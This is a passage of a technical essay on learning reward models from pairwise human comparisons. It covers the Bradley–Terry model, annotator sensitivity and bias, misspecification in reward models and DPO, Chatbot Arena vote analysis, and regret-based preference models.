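Training on SHP gave higher accuracy than training on the two safety-related datasets despite SHP's smaller margins, which fits the idea that connectivity matters. But four datasets can't establish much. The best result came from training and testing on the same kind of data, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity. The correct answers for the test came from another reward model, so the accuracies measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

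A large reward gap between two answers makes it easy to learn which is better but hard to learn by how much. If annotators pick the better answer about half the time, an error of one percentage point in estimating that rate changes the estimated gap by 0.04, but if the true rate is 98%, an estimate of 99% changes it by 0.7. Sun and colleagues conclude from a similar calculation that annotators should compare answers that are relatively close in reward, but people also make the most mistakes on these pairs.

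More comparisons also bring rapidly diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much true reward a policy can gain from M comparisons if its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most K. In their model, where the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gain is at most

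σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because learning from comparisons resembles picking the best of many random draws, and the best of a million draws is not much better than the best of a thousand. Up to constants, a suitable choice of pairs achieves this bound. The formula implies that K should grow only with the logarithm of M. A smaller K wastes information, and a larger one lets the policy exploit errors in the reward model.

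Their experiment is a 2026 example of such a pipeline. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and used each answer in one pair, for a total of 300,000 comparisons. A reward model with 70 billion parameters labeled the preferred answer in each pair, and they trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. The square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. If the gain is proportional to that square root, increasing M from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the gain by only about a quarter.

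### Learning the order without the scale

Some uses of a reward model depend only on the order of its scores. In best-of-N sampling, a language model produces N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Squaring the scores, or transforming them in some other way, doesn't change the pick as long as their order stays the same. Sun and colleagues argue that the Bradley–Terry model is therefore more than developers need, since it is also meant to estimate choice probabilities accurately.

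A reward function can be learned from pairwise comparisons by assuming only that the chance of picking the better answer rises with the value gap, between 50% and 100%. This is weaker than assuming a particular curve, such as the Bradley–Terry curve or Thurstone's normal curve, both of which satisfy it. Under this assumption, it can be proved that a model that predicts annotators' choices accurately enough will also mostly rank answers by their true value, provided annotators are right often enough. Any good classifier can therefore be used to learn the reward. One method ignores the pairing, predicts from each answer alone whether it won its comparison, and uses the log-odds of winning as the score.

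A weakness of this method is that an answer's chance of winning depends on its opponent as well as its own value. A mediocre answer may win easily if the other answers to its prompt are terrible. The broader argument holds for best-of-N sampling, but not for training with a KL penalty or for DPO. In the example with three answers, changing one reward from 1 to 1.9 kept the order the same but changed which answer the policy gave most often.

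In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) assume that utility is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner can't choose which pairs people compare. They show that if people never make mistakes, the learner can efficiently learn to predict their choices on new pairs of the same kind, but may be unable to learn the weights. Suppose one answer in every pair is both more accurate and shorter than the other. Any positive weights on accuracy and brevity predict every choice correctly, so the data don't show how much accuracy people would give up for a shorter answer.

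Noise can make even prediction hard. If the data consist mostly of near-ties, each answer is almost a coin flip, and the number of comparisons needed can grow exponentially as the permitted error rate falls. But noise of a known form can also help. Ge and colleagues cite an earlier result that the weights are efficiently learnable if choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the pairs vary enough in every feature. The learner can then infer the sizes of the gaps from the frequency of errors, but only because it knows exactly how the two are related.

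Ge and colleagues prove that a learner can efficiently recover the weights, with or without noise, if it can choose its own questions. For example, it could ask people to compare an answer with a slightly less accurate but much shorter one, and vary the difference in length until they are indifferent.

Sun and colleagues suggest comparing answers to different prompts as another way to choose better pairs. Answers to the same prompt from one language model tend to be similar in value, so annotators often pick the worse one. If the values are normally distributed and the sensitivity times their standard deviation is 1, annotators pick the better answer 67% of the time, or 78% if the values are twice as spread out. Under fairly general conditions, pairs drawn from different prompts have larger value gaps on average and so produce more correct labels. Such pairs would also link the scores of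 different prompts, which comparisons within a prompt leave separate. But the proof assumes that a given value gap is equally easy to see in both kinds of pair. This may not hold, because Tversky and Russo found that rectangles were harder to compare when their shapes differed, and answers to different prompts can differ much more than that, as a poem and a piece of code do.

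## What a fixed-noise model learns when discriminability varies

Suppose one answer is worth 2 units more than another, but annotators compare the two with a sensitivity β of only 0.25. The log-odds of picking the better answer are then 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so annotators pick it 62% of the time. A reward model with β fixed at 1 learns a value gap of 0.5 from these choices, a quarter of the true gap.

A policy trained on these scores gives the worse answer too often. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often, the best policy's odds of giving the better answer are e^(gap/λ), where the gap is the difference in reward and λ is the penalty. With λ = 0.5, the true gap gives odds of e⁴, or about 55 to 1, while the learned gap gives odds of e¹, or about 2.7 to 1. The policy therefore gives the worse answer 27% of the time instead of 2%.

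If β were 0.25 for every pair, developers could restore the right odds by cutting λ to 0.125. But β may be 1 for another pair with a true gap of 1. The reward model learns that gap correctly, and λ = 0.5 gives the correct odds of 7.4 to 1. Cutting λ to 0.125 would raise them to about 3,000 to 1.

### Close pairs and hidden differences

Annotators may split almost evenly because two answers are about equally good, or because one is much better in a way they don't notice. Wenqian Xing's *Attention Limited Reward Learning* calls the first kind of comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". Two summaries of a medicine's leaflet that differ only in wording are close in value. If one also gets the maximum dose wrong in its fourth paragraph, the difference in value is large, but annotators who don't check the figure will miss it. The Bradley–Terry model infers a small gap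 in both cases, so training a system on its scores does little to discourage the wrong dose.

Xing argues that hidden differences are common where evaluation matters most, for example when an answer is fluent but misleading, or when a plan looks helpful but creates long-run risks. This is plausible, but Xing doesn't measure how often such differences occur in training data.

In Xing's model, the log-odds of picking one answer over another are

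η + β × (value gap),

where both η and β can differ from pair to pair. The default η is a lean towards one answer that doesn't depend on its value, such as a lean towards whichever answer comes first. The model is based on the economic theory of rational inattention, in which a person weighs the benefit of choosing well against the cost of finding out more. The more costly the information about a pair, the lower β is. Xing treats the formula as motivated by this theory rather than derived from it, and the results below hold whatever makes β vary.

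Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label is most informative about the reward gap between two answers when annotators are equally likely to choose either one, which is why Sun and colleagues recommend comparing answers that are close in reward. But in Xing's model, the information in a label is also proportional to β². If β is zero, annotators pick at random whatever the gap, so their labels carry no information about it.

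### When one reward function can fit the choices

If β varies between pairs, there may be no scores that reproduce people's choices. Suppose annotators compare A with B, B with C, and C with A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once.

Xing shows that this condition is also sufficient, so scores that reproduce the choices exactly exist if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of compared pairs. We can find the scores by giving one answer a score of 0 and adding up the log-odds along a chain of comparisons to each other answer. If every loop adds up to zero, all chains to the same answer give the same score.

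The log-odds around a loop can fail to add up to zero even without a cycle of majorities, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The Bradley–Terry model rules out such cycles because it implies weak stochastic transitivity, as Toyoda notes in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026). Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, explain that a cycle of majorities appears only when the part of the log-odds that no scores can reproduce dominates the rest.

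Meeting the condition doesn't show that the scores are correct. Suppose β is 1 for every pair, but annotators have a default of 1.5 in favour of answers with a table over answers without one. This has the same effect as adding a bonus of 1.5 to the score of every answer with a table, so every loop still adds up to zero. The reward model fits perfectly but learns value plus bonus, so it ranks an answer with a table above an answer without one that is worth 1 more.

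The condition also does not restrict the fit when the comparisons form no loops. Reward-learning data usually have no loops because each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so only the network's use of shared features restricts the fit.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, by Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, gives another way to tell whether scores exist. It proves that the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected answers are independent draws from two separate distributions. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability among preferred answers to its probability among rejected ones. Developers can make the draws independent by using one generator for good answers and another for bad ones. Independence fails badly when they create each preferred answer by editing the rejected one,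 so the model may not fit such data.

### A correct majority for every pair and a wrong ranking

Developers fit scores whether or not the loops add up to zero. Xing gives an example in which most people judge every pair correctly, yet the fitted scores put the answers in the wrong order.

The true values of answers A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. The log-odds of picking the better answer are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small positive number. This could happen if A were long and technical, while B and C were short answers in the same format and C had an obvious flaw. People would then find it easy to compare B with C but hard to compare either with A, much as Tversky and Russo's inmates found it hard to compare rectangles of different shapes.

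Suppose annotators compare all three pairs equally often. Set C's score to 0 and call the other scores a and b. At the best fit, the model predicts as many wins for each answer as it actually has. When the log-odds t are small, the choice probability is about 1/2 + t/4, so we can match the log-odds instead of the probabilities:

- For A, (a − b) + a = ε + ε, so 2a − b = 2ε.
- For B, (b − a) + b = −ε + 5ε, so 2b − a = 4ε.

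Doubling the first equation and adding the second gives 3a = 8ε. So A's score is 8ε/3 and B's is 10ε/3, and the fitted model ranks B above A.

The error arises because differences between scores must add up to zero around a loop, but the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε. The fit therefore subtracts 5ε/3 from each of the three. For A over B, that is more than the original ε, so the sign changes. In general, when the log-odds are small, the fit is a projection, which keeps the part that scores can reproduce and discards the rest.

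The reversal also holds without the approximation. With ε = 0.4, the exact scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C.

| Pair | True gap | β | People pick the better answer | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A, C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B, C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

A system that picks the highest-scoring answer would now choose B. With λ = 0.5 and a reference policy that gives all three answers equally often, a policy trained on the true values gives A 7.4 times as often as B, while one trained on the fitted scores gives B 1.3 times as often as A.

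Voting theory offers another explanation. Hollender and Kraiczy note in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) that when annotators compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives the same ranking as the Borda count, which here ranks answers by their average win rate. A narrowly beats both B and C, and its average is 60%. B narrowly loses to A but beats C often enough to average 64%, so the fit ranks B above A. A beats C only narrowly because people have trouble seeing that A is better.

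Moderate transitivity, which people's choices often satisfy, doesn't prevent such reversals. If the log-odds of A over C were 1.1ε instead of ε, the choices would be moderately transitive, but B would still rank first.

### How the choice of pairs changes the result

The fitted scores also depend on which pairs developers ask about. Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting the Bradley–Terry model minimises the average KL divergence between people's choice probabilities and the model's, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compared it. If some set of scores can match the choice probabilities for every pair, the weights make no difference with enough data. Otherwise, the model fits common pairs better at the expense of rare ones.

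In the example with three answers, the pairs share the correction of 5ε in inverse proportion to how often annotators compare them. With people's choice rates unchanged, the fitted ranking becomes correct if annotators compare A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, because that pair's share then falls below ε. If they compare A with B a tenth as often as the others, the fitted log-odds of A over B are about −3.2ε, whereas the log-odds in people's choices are ε.

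The same happens with shared features. Suppose that a reward model scores answers only by accuracy, and that the better answer is more accurate by the same amount in every pair. Annotators pick it 90% of the time when the answers are short but 60% when they are long. The model must predict one rate for both kinds of pair. With equal numbers of short and long pairs, it predicts 75%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.1. With nine short pairs for every long one, it predicts 87%, a gap of 1.9. So the weight the model gives to accuracy depends on the mix of prompts.

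More data doesn't remove this error. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues altered choice probabilities so that no scores could reproduce them, without changing the scores that fit best. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in estimating those best-fitting scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07, but the average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. When the Bradley–Terry model was correct, this second error fell to 2.8 points.

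Direct preference optimisation has the same weakness. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that it finds the best weighted fit among the rewards the language model can represent, with weights that depend on how often each pair is compared. In the paper's example, β is the same for every pair, and three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable parameter, which can make the first answer more probable only by making the second less probable. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third answers, training raises the probability of the first, because people prefer it to the third. This lowers the probability of the second answer, the best of the three, and the average reward falls below that of the untrained policy. With equal numbers of comparisons for all pairs, the second answer would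 become the most probable.

A reward model with too few adjustable weights can even contradict a unanimous preference. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) review this result for linear rewards, which are weighted sums of features, in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. In their example of the restriction, three answers have 0, 1 and 2 units of the only feature, and the middle one can never have the highest reward, however many people like it best. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomials of any fixed degree and some small neural networks can also contradict unanimous preferences. This can't happen if every answer has its own score and annotators compare all pairs equally often, because when everybody ranks x above y, x wins at least as often as y against every other answer, so its average win rate is higher.

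### Reward, sensitivity and default

A more flexible model could give each pair its own β and η, but then the data would no longer determine the rewards. If people pick x over y 62% of the time, all we know is that the log-odds are 0.5. Many combinations give this figure:

| Value of x minus value of y | β | Default towards x | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | x is much better, but this is hard to see |
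| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | x is slightly better |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | They are equally good, but people lean towards x |
| −1 | 1 | 1.5 | x is worse, but people lean strongly towards it |

Xing proves that the same is true of a whole dataset. For any rewards and any sensitivities, there are defaults that reproduce all the choice probabilities exactly. So we can't find the correct rewards by using a larger neural network or collecting more comparisons of the same kind. A Bayesian prior would favour some rewards over others, but that preference would come from the prior, not the data.

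If there are no defaults and β is always positive, the ambiguity is smaller, because most annotators then prefer the better answer in each pair. In the example with three answers, only rewards that rank A above B and B above C fit the data. A method that followed the majorities would therefore find the correct order, which the Bradley–Terry fit reverses. The sizes of the gaps remain unknown, since true values of 100, 1 and 0 fit as well as 2, 1 and 0 if β is low enough for the pairs that include A. Xing's argument is therefore weaker against methods that need only the order than against methods that need the gaps, such as training with a KL penalty. But annotators never compare most pairs of answers, so there is usually no majority to follow.

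Estimators that allow for varying noise must therefore restrict how β can vary, or use evidence beyond the choices, such as response times.

Finding out which of two answers is better can also take many labels. Suppose there is no default and the gap is either δ or −δ, where δ now stands for a value gap rather than a threshold. Xing shows that any method with an error rate of at most α needs at least

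4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

independent labels. Halving β therefore quadruples this minimum. A simple majority vote behaves in much the same way. With a gap of 2 and a permitted error rate of 5%, it needs 3 labels if β is 1, about 43 if β is 0.25, and about 1,080 if β is 0.05.

The information in a dataset therefore depends on both the number of labels and how well annotators could judge the pairs. When gaps are small, 16 labels with β = 0.25 carry about as much information as one label with β = 1. If annotators can judge a pair four times as sensitively by spending less than 16 times as long on it, developers should pay for the extra time rather than for more labels.

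When annotators have a default, collecting more labels can increase confidence in the wrong answer. If the gap is 2 and β is 0.25, but annotators have a default of 1 towards the worse answer, the log-odds of picking the better one are 0.25 × 2 − 1 = −0.5. Only 38% pick it, so the majority favours the worse answer.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Xing used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, to see whether real comparisons fail the loop condition. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

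The dataset had 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and then pairs of models with fewer than 100 remaining votes. The largest group of models still linked by comparisons had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Xing split the log-odds for these pairs into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic part that they can't. Xing then calculated the cyclic part's share of the total sum of squares, weighting each pair by its number of votes.

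The cyclic share was 4.2%. Some cycles arise by chance, so Xing simulated 2,000 datasets in which a Bradley–Terry model generated the votes. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% across these datasets, and the probability of a share of at least 4.2% was 0.008. This is good evidence that no single set of scores generates the votes.

The misfit is small, however. After a rough correction for chance, the best scores lose about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison, or a typical error of about two percentage points on an evenly split pair. No single loop of three models stood out. So the scores summarise these votes well, and the result gives no reason to think that the ranking of the models is badly wrong.

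The test also can't show that varying sensitivity caused the misfit, because the votes pool many people and prompts. Disagreement between people can produce cycles of majorities, as in Si's snack data, and *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) lists such disagreement among the reasons the Bradley–Terry model may not fit. Pooling can also break the loop condition when people agree about value. Suppose two people agree that three answers are worth 2, 1 and 0, and each person's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, one with β = 0.5 and the other with β = 2.5. On average, they pick the better answer 77% of the time when the gap is 1 and 86% of the time when it is 2. If the pooled choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, 77% at a gap of 1 would imply 92% at a gap of 2.

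The result also depends on how ties are treated. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models, the p-value rose to 0.06, and when Xing also included pairs with few votes, the result was no longer significant. Without ties, the result held when Xing required 50 or 200 votes per pair instead of 100, although the evidence was weaker at 50 (p = 0.046).

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that ties have little to do with how close two models' ratings are. In 106,000 Arena votes, ties were about equally common for closely and widely spaced models, except that they were slightly rarer among the most widely spaced tenth. In a sample of 3,000, ties were 37% more likely on prompts that GPT-4.1 rated as very easy, probably because both models answer such prompts well. This supports leaving ties out when estimating models' scores, since dropping them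 discards little evidence that a gap is small. It also suggests that the value gap between the same two models changes from prompt to prompt, which is another possible source of the cyclic part.

### When variation does no harm

If there are no defaults, a β shared by all pairs does no harm, because λ can offset it. Some variation in β between pairs also does no harm, at least to the order of the answers.

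β can vary while the log-odds around every loop still add up to zero. For example, if the log-odds equal the difference between the logarithms of two answers' values, the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly and learns the logarithm of value. It then ranks the answers correctly whichever pairs annotators compare, so picking the highest-scoring answer is safe. But the gaps between scores are distorted, which still affects training with a KL penalty.

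The order is also correct if annotators compare all pairs equally often and their choices are strongly transitive. Strong transitivity implies that if people pick x over y at least half the time, then x does at least as well as y against every other option. So x's average win rate is at least as high as y's, and the fitted model can't rank x below y. This result covers cases where noise grows along the scale, but generally not cases where difficulty depends on the pair.

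Differences between annotators do less damage if developers assign pairs to them at random. These differences can be large. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Participants' sensitivities ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, so for the smallest difference in the experiment, the least sensitive participant would pick the right bar about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. Annotators may well differ as much when judging answers to prompts, although the task is different.

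With random assignment, the pooled choice rate for a pair still depends only on the value gap and rises with it, so the choices remain strongly transitive. Without it, differences of this size can reverse a ranking. Suppose the true values of A, B and C are again 2, 1 and 0. The least sensitive participant judges A against B and A against C, while the most sensitive judges B against C. B's average win rate is then 66.3% and A's is 66.1%, so the fitted model ranks B first. Random assignment can't help when the difficulty lies in the pair itself, as with the wrong dose in the fourth paragraph, because most annotators will miss the same error.

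## Other wrong assumptions about the person who compares

Even if β were the same for every pair, a learner could still be wrong about the people who make the comparisons. It might assume the wrong β or treat a consistent bias as random error. It might also be wrong about what people judge when they compare two things, about whose values their answers express, or about whether a single comparison can express those values at all.

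### A wrong overall sensitivity

If the scale of a reward model's scores isn't fixed, assuming the wrong β does little harm, because developers can offset it by adjusting the penalty λ. This adjustment doesn't work for learners whose rewards have a fixed scale. For instance, a Bayesian learner may start with a list of candidate reward functions and use people's choices to infer which is most probable. The assumed β then determines how strongly each choice counts as evidence.

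Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied such learners in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* and concluded that assuming too low a β is safer than assuming too high a one. Suppose a learner considers only two candidate utility functions, one in which x is worth 1 more than y and one in which y is worth 1 more than x. Each time the person picks x, the learner multiplies the odds of the first candidate by e^β, and each time she picks y, it divides them by e^β. If x is really better and her true β is 1, she will still pick y in most of five comparisons about one time in eight. Suppose she picks y three times and x twice. Starting from even odds, a learner that assumes the correct β of 1 gives the true candidate a probability of 27%. With an assumed β of 0.1, the probability is 48%, and with 10 it is 0.005%. All three learners favor the false candidate, but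 only the last is so confident that it has no reason to request another comparison.

Two of the paper's propositions generalise this example. When a person picks a worse option, the probability of that choice under the true reward function is at most e^(−β × gap), so it falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. A higher β also concentrates the learner's belief on reward functions that make every choice optimal, whether or not the choices were right.

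A third proposition, meant to show that underestimating β does little harm, is that if a person never errs, the true reward function is a maximum-likelihood estimate for every assumed β. This seems too strong, because among reward functions that rank the options correctly, the likelihood is highest for those with the largest gaps, even if the true gaps are small. A weaker claim does hold for pairwise comparisons. For any positive β, a correct choice has a probability of at least 50% under the true reward function and at most 50% under one that ranks the pair the other way, so correct choices are never evidence for the wrong order.

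The simulations showed the same asymmetry. After five pieces of feedback, learners had to choose among 1,000 candidate reward functions for moving around a grid. Assuming a β of 1 did much more harm when it understated the simulated person's noise than when it overstated it.

Underestimating β does more harm when the learner also chooses what to ask. In one simulation, people were very accurate in comparisons (β = 10) but very poor at demonstrating the task (β = 0.1). A learner that assumed β = 1 for both kinds of feedback gave the comparisons too little weight and asked worse questions. Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven people, using slippery controls to make demonstrations difficult. Estimating β separately for each kind of feedback improved learning from demonstrations and made no difference for comparisons, where people were nearly always right. The separate estimates helped most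 when the learner could choose between the two kinds of feedback. The sample was small, and the researchers estimated β by telling people which reward to pursue, so the estimate helps only if people are equally accurate when they pursue their own goals.

### Biases read as noise

Random errors tend to cancel out as choices accumulate, but biases, like the defaults in Xing's model, don't. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated the effect of treating a bias as noise when learning from demonstrations, where the learner watches a person act. A perfect planner values each action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to, then takes the best action. Chan and colleagues changed one part of this calculation at a time. Short-sighted simulated people discounted the future too steeply or looked only a few steps ahead, optimists overrated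 the chance of good outcomes, and others weighed losses more heavily than gains. The learner either knew the bias or assumed the person was merely noisy, with a β of 10.

In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a more distant one. A learner that expects only random mistakes concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. Inference errors of this kind were so large that the learner could have done better by ignoring the person's behaviour and keeping its initial beliefs.

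A person's bias can make her reward function easier to learn, if the learner models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead drove much the same way under all four, so her driving gave almost no information about which one she had. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged between two cars. Her driving gave about half of the information needed to identify her reward function.

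The model of the bias doesn't have to be exact. Chan and colleagues found that assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength was often much better than assuming noise. Even mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another was better than assuming noise.

A year later, Ghosal and colleagues showed that a learner can sometimes reduce the damage without knowing the bias. They kept the noise model but estimated β from the biased behaviour instead of setting it to 1. This helped with short-sighted people and people who cared mostly about the most intense moment of an experience, but not with optimists. It often did much worse than a correct model of the bias. In both papers, each simulated person had a single bias with a known formula, whereas real people have a mixture of biases, some unknown. The harm a wrong model can do in these simulations may therefore differ from the harm it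 does in practice.

### Coherent choices read as noise

Estimated noise can be high even when a person makes no errors. *What Does Structural Noise Measure?* (Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi, 2026) uses data from four studies in which 1,650 people repeatedly divided a budget between two assets. Each asset had a 50% chance of being the one that paid out, and prices changed from round to round. The researchers modelled each person with a utility function with one parameter for risk aversion and one for aversion to disappointment. A third parameter, σ, measured noise. A high σ means a person often chooses options with a lower fitted utility, so it corresponds to a low β.

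A person's choices can fit this model badly because they contradict one another, so that no utility function could explain them. They can also fit it badly when they are consistent but follow a pattern the model does not include. For example, somebody might always secure the same minimum payment from both assets and spend the rest of the budget on the cheaper one.

The researchers measured both problems in money, as the budget adjustment needed to remove the contradictions and the further adjustment needed to make the choices fit their model. Both measures predicted σ. Among 208 people with no detected contradictions, σ still rose by about 0.027 for every extra 0.01 of misfit. For comparison, the average σ in the four studies ranged from about 0.10 to 0.22.

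They then used three of the studies to predict σ in the fourth, a representative Dutch sample. Using both measures, they explained 82% of the variation between people, compared with only 33% using contradictions alone. All these quantities are calculated from the same choices, so we should expect some association. The result also covers only one kind of task. Still, it is good evidence that σ does not measure only how carefully people choose.

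A reward model can make the same mistake. Suppose an annotator always picks the more accurate of two answers unless it is rude, in which case she picks the other. If the more accurate answer is rude in a quarter of the pairs, she picks it 75% of the time. A reward model that scores only accuracy will learn a reward gap of 1.1 between the two answers and treat a quarter of her choices as errors. If developers then removed annotators with high estimated noise, they would exclude her because she cares about politeness.

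Assuming a particular curve between value gaps and choice probabilities can also lead to unjustified conclusions. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Induced by Strength of Preference*, compare three prizes: a 10% chance of $100, a 50% chance of $40, and a certain $25. Under a standard formula for the utility of money, a risk-seeking person and a risk-averse person can both rank the certain $25 first and the chance of $100 last, and their three value gaps can have the same order of size. If we know only that people choose more consistently when the gap is larger, we can't tell from the order of their choice probabilities which person is risk-seeking. With enough data, a researcher who assumes Thurstone's normal curve may estimate someone's attitude to risk very precisely, but the conclusion will be only as reliable as that assumption.

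### Judging decisions instead of rewards

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare two clips by the total reward in each. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (revised in 2023), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that people also care about the situations in which the clips begin and end. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash. In the second, a car escapes the wall with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because the crash hasn't happened yet, but people will probably prefer the second.

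Their alternative is that people judge clips by regret, meaning how far the actions fall short of the best ones available. If nothing in the task is left to chance,

regret = V(start) − (total reward in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the highest total reward that can still be earned from a given position.

Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and an agent is five steps from its goal, so V(start) is −5. A clip of two steps towards the goal has a total reward of −2 and leaves three steps to go, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. A clip of two steps away also has a total reward of −2 but leaves seven steps to go, so its regret is 4. If people judge by total reward, they pick each clip half the time. If they judge by regret with a β of 1, they pick the clip that moves towards the goal 98% of the time.

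To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game with rewards expressed as money, then asked them to compare clips of it. After removing people who seemed not to understand the task, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The regret model's average prediction loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice a person made, so regret was the better model, but neither model predicted individual choices well. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in total reward, people's choices still varied with how much the agent's position had improved or worsened, which supports the idea that people consider more than the total.

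The choice of model mattered less for the learned behaviour. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always led to nearly optimal behaviour. With between about 18 and 90, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had collected part of the data specifically to improve the total-reward model's results, and without that part, the model performed worse than random behaviour.

One reason is that comparisons by total reward can't determine a constant added to the reward for every step, and this constant can change the best policy. Suppose each step has a reward of -1 until the walker reaches the goal. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, each step earns 1, and the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Comparisons of equally long clips stay the same, because both totals rise by the same amount. Regret does change, since walking towards the goal is no longer optimal. Knox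 and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of all clips determine the best policies if people judge by regret, even if their choices contain no noise. The proof assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour, which is a strong assumption when the task is difficult.

If people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by total reward, it does not learn the reward. With one-step clips, the score it fits is minus the regret, plus an arbitrary constant. In the example, a step towards the goal has a regret of 0 and a step away has a regret of 2. If the constant is 0, the agent goes straight to the goal. If the constant is 1.5, a step towards the goal scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5, so the agent gains 1 every time it goes back and forth and can keep raising its total without reaching the goal. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*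 (Knox et al., 2023) examines this mistake and finds it less harmful than one might expect, provided the learner handles the constant properly.

When annotators compare complete answers to the same prompt and no further reward is available afterwards, the answer with the higher reward also has the lower regret, so both measures give the same ranking. The rankings can differ if annotators compare unfinished work, such as the first few steps of a longer task, or if an answer affects the rest of a conversation.

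Another response is to change how people make the comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested showing people the relevant quantities, training them to use a particular criterion, and rewording the question. All three brought people's choices closer to the intended preference model.

### One score for people who disagree

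When annotators have different values, a single reward function combines those values even if developers never choose a rule for doing so. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by average win rate (the Borda count), as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Their result covers any hidden context, meaning anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the data, such as who she is or what instructions she received.

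Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes mistakes. A beats both B and C 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average win rate is 70%. The fitted scores are about 1.2 for A, 1.5 for B and 0 for C, so B comes first even though most annotators prefer A.

If developers removed C from the comparisons, A would come first, so the winner depends on an answer that nobody ranks first. The fit also does not reflect how much people care, because when nobody makes mistakes, a strong preference and a slight one lead to the same choices. If the majority thinks A is far better than B, and the minority thinks B is only slightly better than A, choosing A could produce much more value in total.

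When choices are very noisy, the strength of people's preferences does affect the result, because each person's choice probabilities then depend almost linearly on β times the value gap. Averaging these probabilities over people ranks the options by the sum of people's utilities, each multiplied by that person's β, so people who discriminate more finely get more weight. Argenziano and Gilboa's planner weights people in the same way, by the inverse of their thresholds, but those weights follow from an explicit axiom. In reward learning, the weights are a side effect of the fitting method and may reflect how long an annotator spends on each pair more than how much the outcome matters to her.

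Distributional preference learning estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range can show that people disagree or that they were judging by different criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the method to data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model can give a harmful answer a high score because the answer is helpful. Using the low end of each range instead of the average made the reward model less likely to favour harmful answers to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. Someone must still decide whose objections should count, because always using the low end lets a minority block an answer that most people want.

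### Values that concern the whole decision rule

Even a single person with consistent values may be unable to express them by comparing one pair at a time. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, consider people who care about how a system behaves across many cases. They may want it to treat similar people equally or to divide benefits fairly, so the choice they prefer in one case depends on what the system does in the others.

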